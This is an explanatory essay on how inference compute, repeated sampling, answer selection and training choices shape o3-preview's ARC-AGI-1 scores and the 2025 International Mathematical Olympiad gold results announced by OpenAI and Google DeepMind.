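# What High-Compute AI Results Describe: o3 on ARC-AGI and the 2025 Olympiad Golds

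## The two results and the terms needed to read them

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In December 2024, four months before o3 went on sale, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reported scores for an unreleased model that it calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3-preview scored 76% at a low compute setting and 88% once the testers lifted the compute limits. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a result on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. Each company's experimental model earned 35 of the 42 points, exactly the mark for a gold medal.

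| System | Test | Announced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | December 2024 | 76% |
| o3-preview, high compute | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | December 2024 | 88% |
| OpenAI, experimental reasoning model | IMO 2025 | July 2025 | 35 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind, advanced Gemini Deep Think | IMO 2025 | July 2025 | 35 of 42 |

The public could not use any of these systems at the time. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less compute per answer. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the olympiad score, wrote that the company would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months (full text in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Google DeepMind said it would give trusted testers access to its system before paying subscribers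 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

That leaves it unclear what the scores measure. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked at the time that what an AI can do depends on how one tests it, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI entries or the amount of compute they used. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports both remarks. To see why compute and method matter so much, it helps to know what the two tests require and how many ways a developer can use one model before submitting an answer.

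### What an ARC-AGI-1 task asks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a machine can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows the solver about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input to produce the whole output grid.

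ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy task with two-by-two grids. Each example input has one coloured cell and three blank ones, and in each output all four cells have that colour. The test input has one cell of a colour not used in the examples, and the correct output is a grid filled with that colour. Real tasks have larger grids and less obvious rules. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition, gives a maximum grid size of 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours.

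An answer with one wrong cell is marked wrong. Blind guessing is hopeless because even a 10-by-10 grid can be filled in 10^100 ways. A solver gets two attempts at each test input and needs only one to be right, so the rules allow a little repeated trying.

The tasks come in four sets. Anyone can download the 400 training tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. Scores on a private set of 100 decide the prize competition. The semi-private set, another 100, dates from mid-2024, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes it as a hold-out for testing closed-source models. It is only semi-private because a company like OpenAI does not hand over its model, so the testers have to send the tasks to the company's servers, and nobody can then guarantee that they stay secret. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as the reason for keeping a separate set.

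Both o3-preview scores come from the semi-private set, which has 100 tasks. Each task is worth about one percentage point, so the two runs differ by roughly a dozen tasks. (Because of rounding, the scores are also reported as 75% and 87%, or as 87.5% for the higher one.) It is riskier to compare them with scores on the other sets, such as the 2024 competition's best result of 55.5% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2024* cites anecdotal evidence that the sets may differ in how hard people find them.

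### How the olympiad works

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. They submit a written proof for each problem, and each proof earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for every problem before the contest. Afterwards, two official markers, known as coordinators, go through each script with representatives of the contestant's country. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025), who was a coordinator at both contests, explains that the scheme sets in advance how many points typical kinds of partial progress earn.

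Some problems ask for a proof of a stated fact, and others ask for a number or a formula. Epoch AI notes in a preview of the 2025 contest that even on these, a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points.

The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year because it depends on how the other contestants do. At most about half of contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* put the gold cutoff at 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants reached it. The cutoff had not been that high since 2005. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' systems scored exactly 35, with complete proofs for the same five problems and no points on the sixth. Three members of the British team also scored 7, 7, 7, 7, 7,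 0, according to British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

Both systems scored 35 of 42, exactly the 2025 gold cutoff, so one point fewer would have earned silver. The 2024 cutoff was 29. Because the cutoff changes from year to year, the score is more informative than the medal.

In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI says it kept to the contestants' conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, no tools and no internet. These conditions determine most of what matters for a human contestant but not for a machine, because a company with enough hardware can run a thousand copies of a model within the same time limit.

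### The parts of a run

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training. The model uses them to calculate a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each complete attempt at a problem is called a sample, and because the draws are random, the same weights can produce different samples for the same problem.

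Inference compute is the computation used to answer a prompt, as opposed to the computation used to train the model. Using more of it does not change the model's weights. Commercial models usually offer a coarse control over it. For example, o3's "low", "medium" and "high" settings control how deeply it reasons before answering, and a higher setting generally uses more tokens.

When there are several samples, a selector chooses which answer to submit. The selector may be a vote among the samples, the model judging its own attempts, a separate checking program, or a person. It chooses without access to the official solution, and a marker or grader awards the points after the answer is submitted. A scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it repeatedly, passes results from one call to the next and decides when to stop. A simple scaffold might ask for a proof, then for criticism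 of that proof, then for a repaired version, repeating the criticism and repair until no criticisms remain.

The configuration is everything that someone chooses when running a model: effort setting, length of reasoning, number of samples, selector, scaffold, instructions and tools. It includes even small choices, such as the general hints on how to approach IMO problems that Google DeepMind put into its system's instructions.

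Benchmark tables rarely include any of this, which leads to bad comparisons. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) objects to comparing o3's 88% with earlier ARC scores, because earlier entrants had far smaller compute budgets and were already known to do better with larger ones.

### One longer chain, or many at once

A developer can use extra inference compute to run one chain of reasoning for longer (depth) or to run many chains in parallel (breadth). In a longer chain, the model works with its earlier steps in view and may notice a mistake and go back. Parallel chains have no access to each other while they run. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) formally defines parallel sampling as drawing independent attempts, then using a separate operation to turn all the answers into one. It defines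 sequential sampling as making attempts that each depend on what came before.

Companies tend to call the broad approach parallel thinking. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) names its two stages sampling and aggregation. Aggregation can either pick one answer or merge several attempts into a new one. According to *ParallelMuse* (2025), picking one answer takes little compute but is often biased, while merging is steadier but requires sorting out which pieces of the intermediate reasoning to keep. Luong and Lockhart write that Deep Think can "explore and combine" several possible solutions, which sounds more like merging than voting.

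Breadth has a practical advantage in a timed contest because the chains can run in parallel. Thirty-two one-hour chains use 32 times as much computing as one, but with enough machines they all finish within an hour. A single chain 32 times as long takes more than a day.

The task determines which of the two improves accuracy more. Breadth works well for contest mathematics with short answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave reasoning models a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens and compared several parallel chains with a single chain repeatedly prompted to keep thinking. The parallel chains were around 22% more accurate, and prolonging the single chain sometimes made the answers worse. *Understanding Performance Gap* also found that parallel sampling with a vote outperformed sequential sampling for all three models it compared on the 2025 AIME, an American contest with numerical answers.

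*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the opposite for long runs of simple steps, where each step builds on the last. Voting over parallel samples from a Gemma 3 model barely helped, while letting the model reason at length, for the same average number of tokens, helped a great deal. But the parallel samples contained no chain of reasoning, so the experiment is good evidence that voting can't replace reasoning and weaker evidence about how many long chains compare with one. Developers can also combine the two methods by running several long chains in parallel.

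### How much repeated sampling can buy

The arithmetic of breadth is short. Say that each sample has a chance p of being right, independently of the others. One sample fails with chance 1 − p, and all k of them fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right, written pass@k, is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem one time in twenty (p = 0.05), its pass@k is 0.34 with 8 samples, 0.81 with 32, and above 0.99 with 100. A model that fails on nearly every attempt can therefore score as if it nearly always succeeds, without any change to its weights.

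But pass@k counts a problem as solved if a right answer lies somewhere in the pile, whether or not anything can find it. An olympiad entry is one proof per problem. Drawing n samples and submitting the one that the selector prefers is best-of-n, and for n = k its success is a product, a decomposition that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses to plan computing budgets:

chance of submitting a right answer = pass@k × chance that the selector picks a right one, given that there is one

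With a perfect selector, the second factor is 1 and best-of-n accuracy equals pass@k. If the selector chooses correctly half the time, the 0.81 for 32 samples falls to 0.40.

Selecting correctly half the time is far better than chance. A selector that chose blindly among the 32 samples would succeed one time in twenty, the same as drawing a single sample. Raising the success rate from 0.05 to 0.40 takes a selector that can tell good answers from bad.

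More samples do not make up for a weak selector, because they bring in more wrong answers as well. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with chance t and a wrong one with chance f, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Each sample is then right and accepted with chance a = tp, and accepted at all with chance s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar derives the result for N samples:

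success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the bracket on the right approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. With p = 0.05 and a checker that accepts every right answer and only 5% of the wrong ones, the ceiling is 0.51. The success rate is already 0.49 at 32 samples, and ten thousand samples would add only two percentage points. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point, that extra samples can make up for a checker that rejects good answers but not for one that accepts bad ones.

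The gap between the two measures can be wide. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a standard set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a vote or a learned scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. ARC-AGI-1 provides an older example, with whole programs in place of samples. In 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the private set, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team.

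The pass@k formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a model's average success rate across a whole test overstates the benefit of repeated sampling. In Iyengar's figures for the same Llama model, the average success rate per try is 27%, which would give 96% success within ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The measured solve rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and ten tries help little on those.

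### Voting, and why it does not suit proofs

Majority voting is the cheapest selector: draw n samples, count the final answers and submit the commonest. It needs no checker and no judge. If a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right with chance p, the vote succeeds whenever more than half the samples are right, so for odd n

chance that the vote is right = sum over j > n/2 of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

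where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. With 33 samples, p = 0.6 becomes about 0.88, and p = 0.4 becomes about 0.12. Voting amplifies whatever the model already leans towards, right or wrong.

When many answers are possible, the right one can win the vote with less than half the samples, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If 30% of samples are right and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the vote will settle on the right answer even though most samples are wrong. If 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, the vote will settle on that answer instead, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. In the problem with p = 0.05, the right answer appears 1.6 times on average among 32 samples, while a tempting error with a 20% chance appears about six times. The right answer is probably among the samples, but a wrong answer will almost always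 win the vote.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two conditions for voting to work. The samples must fall into groups that can be counted, and the correct group must be more likely than any other. ARC answers meet the first condition because two grids are either identical or not.

Voting by grouping identical answers doesn't work for proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ in every line, so 32 proofs will usually form 32 separate groups. When an IMO problem asks for a value, a system could vote on the value, but that would earn at most 1 of the 7 points.

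A system that writes proofs therefore needs a selector that can evaluate them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), an independent benchmark built on new mathematics contests, used one when testing publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked the winning proof.

For contests with numerical answers, the same benchmark uses no selector. It runs each model four times per question and reports the average, which estimates p, or pass@1. Taking the best of the four runs would have given pass@4. Either could appear in a headline as "the model's score", but for a problem with p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5% and pass@4 is about 19%.

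People who cite results like o3-preview's 88% or the olympiad golds interpret them in one of three ways. On the released-model reading, a headline score describes the model the company sells under that name. On the separate-system reading, the score describes the whole configuration, which is different from the product and more expensive. On the weights reading, the score shows what the weights can do with enough inference compute.

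## o3 on ARC-AGI at two levels of compute

The two o3-preview scores bear on all three readings because they came from the same model run at two levels of compute. OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test the model before its release and to present the results on 20 December 2024, the last day of a series of product announcements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at both levels on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize ran the tests, but OpenAI chose the levels, which were 6 and 1,024 samples per task.

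| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

ARC Prize's table labels the low-compute runs "high efficiency" and the high-compute runs "low efficiency". The semi-private scores are not whole numbers because some of the 100 tasks have more than one test input, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024).

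OpenAI's earlier models had scored far lower than o3. GPT-4o scored 5%, and o1, the reasoning model before o3, scored 32% at its high setting. The two people who tried the private tasks did better than o3, scoring 97% and 98%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*. But low-compute methods had also improved a lot by then. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private set.

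Both public scores are higher than the semi-private ones, which is normal for this benchmark. A large gap could mean that a model had seen the public answers, which anyone can download. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from ARC Prize, reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. The gaps for o3-preview at the two levels of compute are 7 and 4 points, within the 10 points that ARC Prize's current testing policy accepts, so there is no strong sign that its scores came from having seen public answers.

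### Where the extra compute went

Dividing the 33.5 million tokens of the low-compute run on the semi-private set by 100 tasks and 6 samples per task gives about 55,800 tokens per sample. The same calculation for the high-compute run gives about 55,700. So at the high setting the model made about 170 times as many attempts of about the same average length. ARC Prize puts the compute ratio at roughly 172, close to the ratios of samples (171) and tokens (170).

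o3 took about eleven times as long per task at the high-compute setting but used about 170 times as much compute, so it must have run many of its samples in parallel.

The public runs are harder to explain. The totals work out to about 46,000 tokens per sample at the low setting but only 23,000 at the high one, and total tokens rose 86-fold. ARC Prize gives no reason. The model may have drawn fewer than 1,024 samples on some of the public tasks, or one of the totals may be wrong. The 172-fold figure is therefore reliable only for the two semi-private runs.

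The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) calculated that, at the high setting, o3 wrote about 137 pages per attempt and about 43 million words across all its attempts at one task, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

### How 1,024 samples became two answers

ARC Prize did not report how the 1,024 candidate grids were narrowed to the two permitted submissions, and OpenAI published little about how o3 worked.

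Mitchell understood the samples to be independent queries with the same prompt, with the most common answer chosen as the final one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reached the same view in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), partly because OpenAI had already published majority-vote scores over 64 samples for o1. François Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report, guessed that o3 used a more elaborate method, searching through possible chains of thought while a second model evaluated them. Chollet called this speculation, and Lambert thought it misguided.

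The token counts suggest that o3 generated independent samples, but they don't prove it. At the high setting, the model wrote 57 million tokens per task, far too many for one chain of reasoning, so it must have written many. The average chain was the same length with 6 chains as with 1,024, as expected if the attempts were independent. A branching search could also have kept the average constant, but only by coincidence or by design. The counts don't show whether a vote or a scoring model selected the final answers.

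Voting alone could explain the improvement. Suppose 15% of samples contain the right grid and the wrong grids all differ. With six samples and ties broken at random, the right grid is among the two submissions about 36% of the time. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 154 times and wins easily. A commenter in the forum thread *o3* similarly inferred that if voting was the method, any single sample was probably wrong on the tasks that only the high setting solved.

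If the submitted answers were chosen by vote, 87.5% is roughly the share of tasks on which the correct grid was one of the model's two most common answers. A good scoring model could instead have picked out correct grids that appeared only a few times in a thousand samples. In that case, the same score would be much weaker evidence of what the model usually answers.

### The spending limit and the changing bill

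ARC Prize limits spending because a brute-force search could solve ARC tasks if spending were unlimited. The limit for its public leaderboard was $10,000 for 500 tasks, 400 public and 100 semi-private. o3's low-compute setting stayed within that limit. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost of the public run as $6,677, and the semi-private run adds about $2,000 at the same price per token. The low-compute score of 75.7% therefore took first place on the leaderboard, while the high-compute score of 87.5% did not qualify.

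At first ARC Prize gave no cost for the high setting because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. Willison estimated it roughly by taking the cost of the low-compute run on the public set, about $17 per task, and multiplying by 172. That gives about $2,900 per task, or $1,148,444 for the whole set.

The token counts suggest that this is about double what it should be for the public set. ARC Prize's original costs work out to $60 per million tokens, which was OpenAI's price for o1's output. At that price, the 9.5 billion tokens of the high-compute public run cost $570,000, or about $1,400 per task. On the semi-private set, where compute did rise about 170-fold, the high-compute run cost $342,000 at the same price, or about $3,400 per task.

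In March 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimates tenfold. In early April, press reports such as *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) put the new figure for the high setting at about $30,000 per task. According to Ord, ARC Prize had noticed that its assumed price for o3 was a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model, so it used o1-pro's price until OpenAI announced o3's actual price. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price, and the estimate fell most of the way back to its earlier level.

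| Price assumed | Per million tokens | Low setting, per task | High setting, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The costs per task in this table are the semi-private token counts multiplied by each price. The token counts never changed, so the tenfold jump came entirely from a new guess about price. o1-pro also may not have been a fair stand-in. Lambert cites a report that o1-pro votes over several parallel answers. If so, its price per token may already cover some parallel sampling, and applying that price to a token count that includes every sample would count the cost of that sampling twice.

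Published figures still disagree. ARC Prize's results page lists $66,772 for the low public run, a figure left over from March 2025 that uses o1-pro's price; at o3-pro's price it would be about $8,900. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives $200 per task for the low setting and $20,000 for the high one, and the $20,000 figure matches none of the three prices. A cautious estimate is that the high semi-private run would have cost a customer between $340,000 and $3.4 million, with the lower end more likely. These estimates do not cover what the run cost OpenAI in hardware and electricity.

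Even the low run's place on the leaderboard depended on the assumed price. At o1-pro's price, it would have cost about $20,000 on the semi-private tasks alone, twice the $10,000 limit for all 500 tasks. ARC Prize's current policy applies that limit to each semi-private run. At o3-pro's price, the low run costs $2,680, well under the limit, and the high run costs about 46 times the limit.

### Reading a trend from two points

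A 172-fold increase in compute is about 7.4 doublings, so the 11.8-point rise in the semi-private score averages about 1.6 points per doubling. The error rate fell by roughly half on both sets, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set.

It is tempting to extend this into a rule, but any number of curves pass through two points. Three of them, for the semi-private set:

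| Curve through both scores | Score at 78 samples | Score with another 172-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in points for every doubling | 81.6% | 99.3% |
| Same fraction of errors removed by every doubling | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Early rise, then flat from 64 samples on | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The third curve is plausible if the answers were selected by vote, because voting stops improving the score once the most common answers are clear. In that case, most of the money spent at the high setting did not improve the score. One more run at 78 samples, halfway between the two settings on a log scale, would have cost about $26,000 at the original price and could have ruled out the third curve or shown that it was likely. It could not have distinguished between the first two curves, which differ at that point by one task in a hundred.

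The gains may shrink as compute increases. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that scores plotted against the logarithm of compute tend to follow an S-curve. In the repeated-sampling experiments of *Large Language Monkeys*, the curve looks straight from about 20% to about 80%. One o3-preview score is near the top of that range and the other is above it, where such a curve flattens. So 1.6 points per doubling is probably an average of larger gains at first and smaller gains later.

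The small number of tasks adds further uncertainty. If the 100 semi-private tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 83% for the low score and from about 80% to 93% for the high score. Treating the two runs as independent gives a gain of 11.8 points, plus or minus 10.6, or 0.2 to 3.0 points per doubling of compute.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because both runs used the same tasks, and a task that is hard at one setting is usually hard at the other. If the high run solved every task the low run solved plus twelve more, a split that lopsided would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 times. The public set gives better evidence. The model solved 331 of its 400 tasks in the low run and 366 in the high run, a gain of 8.7 points, give or take 4.6, even on the pessimistic calculation. The extra samples almost certainly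 helped, but how much they helped per doubling is not known precisely. Mitchell was right that a benchmark like this needs more than 100 hidden tasks.

Even with 1,024 samples per task, o3 failed to solve 34 of the public tasks, and ARC Prize described these 34 as straightforward for people. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* found that o3 beat the average paid online worker on small grids and did worse on the largest ones, although grid size made no difference to how hard people found a task. If the model consistently misread large grids, a vote among its samples would not have corrected the error.

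### One model, two configurations

Even so, the two o3-preview runs are the cleanest comparison in the o3 results. Going from o1's 32% to o3-preview's 75.7% changes the model, its training and the compute per task at once. Forethought notes that even o3-preview's low setting used more than ten times the inference compute of o1's low setting, and that nobody published scores for the two models at the same cost. Ord later concluded from the repriced chart that o3 was barely above the o1 trend, but that conclusion relied on o1-pro's price. At $27 per task, the low run is back near its original place on the chart.

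The only reported difference between the two o3-preview runs is the number of samples. In April 2025, ARC Prize described both as the same model. The tasks, the tester and the two-submission rule were also the same, and the equal sample lengths on the semi-private set are consistent with this description. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the weights to confirm that the model was the same. If it was, the 12-point difference comes from the configuration, even if OpenAI used a different selector at the high setting, since the selector is part of the configuration.

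The same weights scored 76% or 88% depending on a setting that OpenAI chose for the test. This counts against the simplest form of the released-model reading, in which a model has one score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* had already argued that comparing two systems by their answers alone does not work when compute varies.

Even the low-compute setting used 6 samples and about 335,000 tokens per task, so extra compute boosted the 75.7% score as well as the 87.5% one. At the original price, the low setting cost $20 per task, four times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people to solve one. ARC Prize published no score for a single sample, so the two scores show the gain from 6 samples to 1,024 but not the gain from 1 to 6, which could be larger.

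### What the model had trained on

ARC Prize labels the o3 results "tuned" in its charts. It explained in its December 2024 report that OpenAI trained the model on "75% of the Public Training set", or 300 of the 400 tasks. The training tasks are separate from the 400 public evaluation tasks and the semi-private evaluation tasks.

Later accounts describe this differently. In April 2025 ARC Prize wrote of "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Read literally, that would be 750 of the 1,000 tasks, which would have to include hundreds of evaluation tasks. Ord wrote of 75% of the public test set, which would make the public scores close to worthless. The original wording is the earliest and most specific, and Mitchell, writing the day after the announcement, also gives 300 of the 400 training tasks.

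Training on those tasks was within the rules. ARC Prize publishes them so that solvers can learn the format and the basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, that the other tasks use. An OpenAI employee said at the time that the tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company did no further fine-tuning on ARC for the final version. Still, training on them makes comparisons with models that weren't trained on them less fair, and it fits poorly with the aim of a test that nobody can prepare for.

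o3 had the same ARC training in both runs, so the training matters less for the gap between them and cannot by itself explain why 1,024 samples did better than 6. It may have affected the size of the gap, because practice on similar puzzles could raise the chance that a sample is right, and the benefit of voting depends on that chance. It may also have raised both scores considerably. As of December 2024, ARC Prize had not tested o3 without the ARC training, and according to Ord, OpenAI had released no results by April 2025 showing how much of the score came from it.

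## What was run to win olympiad gold in 2025

ARC Prize published sample counts, token counts and running times for o3-preview. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no sample or token counts for their 2025 IMO entries, and said only that their running times were within the contest's limit. The public record consists of their announcements, interviews with the people involved, and papers that Google released later.

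| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Experimental reasoning model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | Announcement doesn't mention them |
| Parallel reasoning | "Multi-agent", many lines of reasoning at once | Explores several solutions at once and combines them |
| Training | General-purpose reinforcement learning | Extra reinforcement learning, including on theorem-proving data |
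| Contest-specific help | None announced | Corpus of solutions, hints in the instructions |
| Markers | Three former medallists whom OpenAI hired | IMO coordinators |
| Number of chains, selector, tokens | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cost | "Very expensive", no figure | Not disclosed |

### OpenAI's run

OpenAI's core team was Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, and their final push took about two months. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, and focused on tasks whose results are hard to check. In the announcement that Willison reproduces, Brown contrasts olympiad proofs, which take experts hours to grade, with AIME answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

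The team then increased inference compute in depth and breadth. Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds, OpenAI's Deep Research tool for minutes and this model for hours. Hsu says in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the longer thinking time came towards the end of the project and gave surprising gains. Gold did not seem within reach to Hsu until Wei had graded one of these long test runs.

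Less is known about how much the system did in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with all three researchers, Brown says that the run scaled up parallel compute and had "a multi-agent component", but declines to describe the techniques. He told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that the system ran many lines of reasoning at once. Asked what the computing power had cost, he gave no figure but called it "very expensive".

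"Multi-agent" could mean independent copies of the model, as o3-preview's samples probably were, with a selector choosing among their proofs. It could also mean agents that criticise each other's work or divide a problem between them. The pass@k formula applies only to independent copies. If the agents communicated, no number of separate samples would reproduce what the system did.

OpenAI waited until the contestants had finished and the problems were online, then gave the problems to the model at about 1 a.m. Hsu made sure the system stayed stable while Wei read the model's partial progress as it came in. Wei also checked the results by hand, but others did the official grading. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone steered the model, but no outsider observed the run.

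The team posted the original proofs for transparency, although it could have had ChatGPT rewrite them to be more readable. Wei admits that the proofs' style is "a little atrocious".

### Google DeepMind's run

Luong and Lockhart list four things that went into Google's entry. The model used parallel thinking. Google also trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on more data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It gave the model access to "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" and added general hints on olympiad problems to the instructions.

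Only parallel thinking is extra inference compute. The additional training changed the weights, so the olympiad model differed from the ordinary Deep Think in more than how long it ran. The hints are part of the configuration and take almost no compute to process. The corpus is harder to classify, because "access" could mean that Google trained the model on the solutions, which would have changed the weights, or that the model could consult them while it worked, like a reference book, which human contestants may not bring.

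Google's result is much harder to interpret than o3-preview's pair of scores. Google announced one olympiad score for a system that had more compute, more training, a corpus and hints, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI stressed that its own model was not specific to the IMO and that its techniques were general. The model could not look anything up during the exam, but Brown also wrote that OpenAI had spent the previous months collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematics data. Both companies had therefore prepared their models for mathematics, though Google had done more to prepare its system for this contest.

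The two systems also wrote different proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) points out that on problem 2, a geometry problem, OpenAI's solution was analytic and Google's was more geometric.

### Who marked the proofs

IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points and said that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But Google noted at the end of its announcement that the review did not extend to "our system, processes, or underlying model". The review therefore doesn't establish how many other proofs the system wrote and discarded.

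OpenAI did not officially enter the IMO. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, the IMO had approached the company months earlier about a formal mathematics contest, and OpenAI declined because it was working in natural language. Three former medallists from outside the company graded each proof, and OpenAI finalised a score only when all three agreed.

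Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that nobody could claim gold-medal performance without using the IMO's grading guideline. This is a fair point, since the score was exactly on the cutoff. But a marking scheme matters most for partial progress, and a complete, correct proof should earn 7 points under any scheme. OpenAI posted its proofs for anyone to check. Epoch AI examined both companies' solutions and credits the two systems with solving all five problems "without a single logical gap".

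A more serious concern is whether anyone outside the companies would have known if the proofs had been bad. Terence Tao pointed out that a team's results look better if it can silently withdraw after performing poorly. Google had arranged the marking with the organisers beforehand, so they would have known about a failure. For OpenAI, the public has only the company's word that it ran the exam once and would have reported a lower score, though there is no evidence that it did otherwise.

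### What Google disclosed later

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests Google used to prepare for the olympiad. The most relevant is the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 proof problems that make up five complete olympiad exams. Eighteen of the problems are new, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six come from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Human experts marked the proofs on the usual 0–7 scale.

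The gold-medal system earned 65.7% of the available points. Converting the published percentages into points per paper makes them comparable with the contest result:

| Problems | Share of points | Average per 42-point paper |
|---|---|---|
| 18 new problems (three papers) | 61.1% | 25.7 |
| IMO 2024, altered | 76.2% | 32 |
| USAMO 2025 | 69.0% | 29 |
| All 30 benchmark problems | 65.7% | 27.6 |
| IMO 2025, the contest itself | 83.3% | 35 |

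On an average paper of this kind the system would have scored about 28 points, seven fewer than it did at the olympiad. Against the 2024 cutoff of 29, that is a silver medal. Even this average may be flattering, because the benchmark guided the system's development. Google had human experts grade 170 internal systems on these problems during its IMO effort, and a developer who picks systems by their score on a test will tend to get a high score on that test. (The bronze-level Deep Think that Google sold to subscribers, which Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says also uses parallel thinking, scored 37.6%.)

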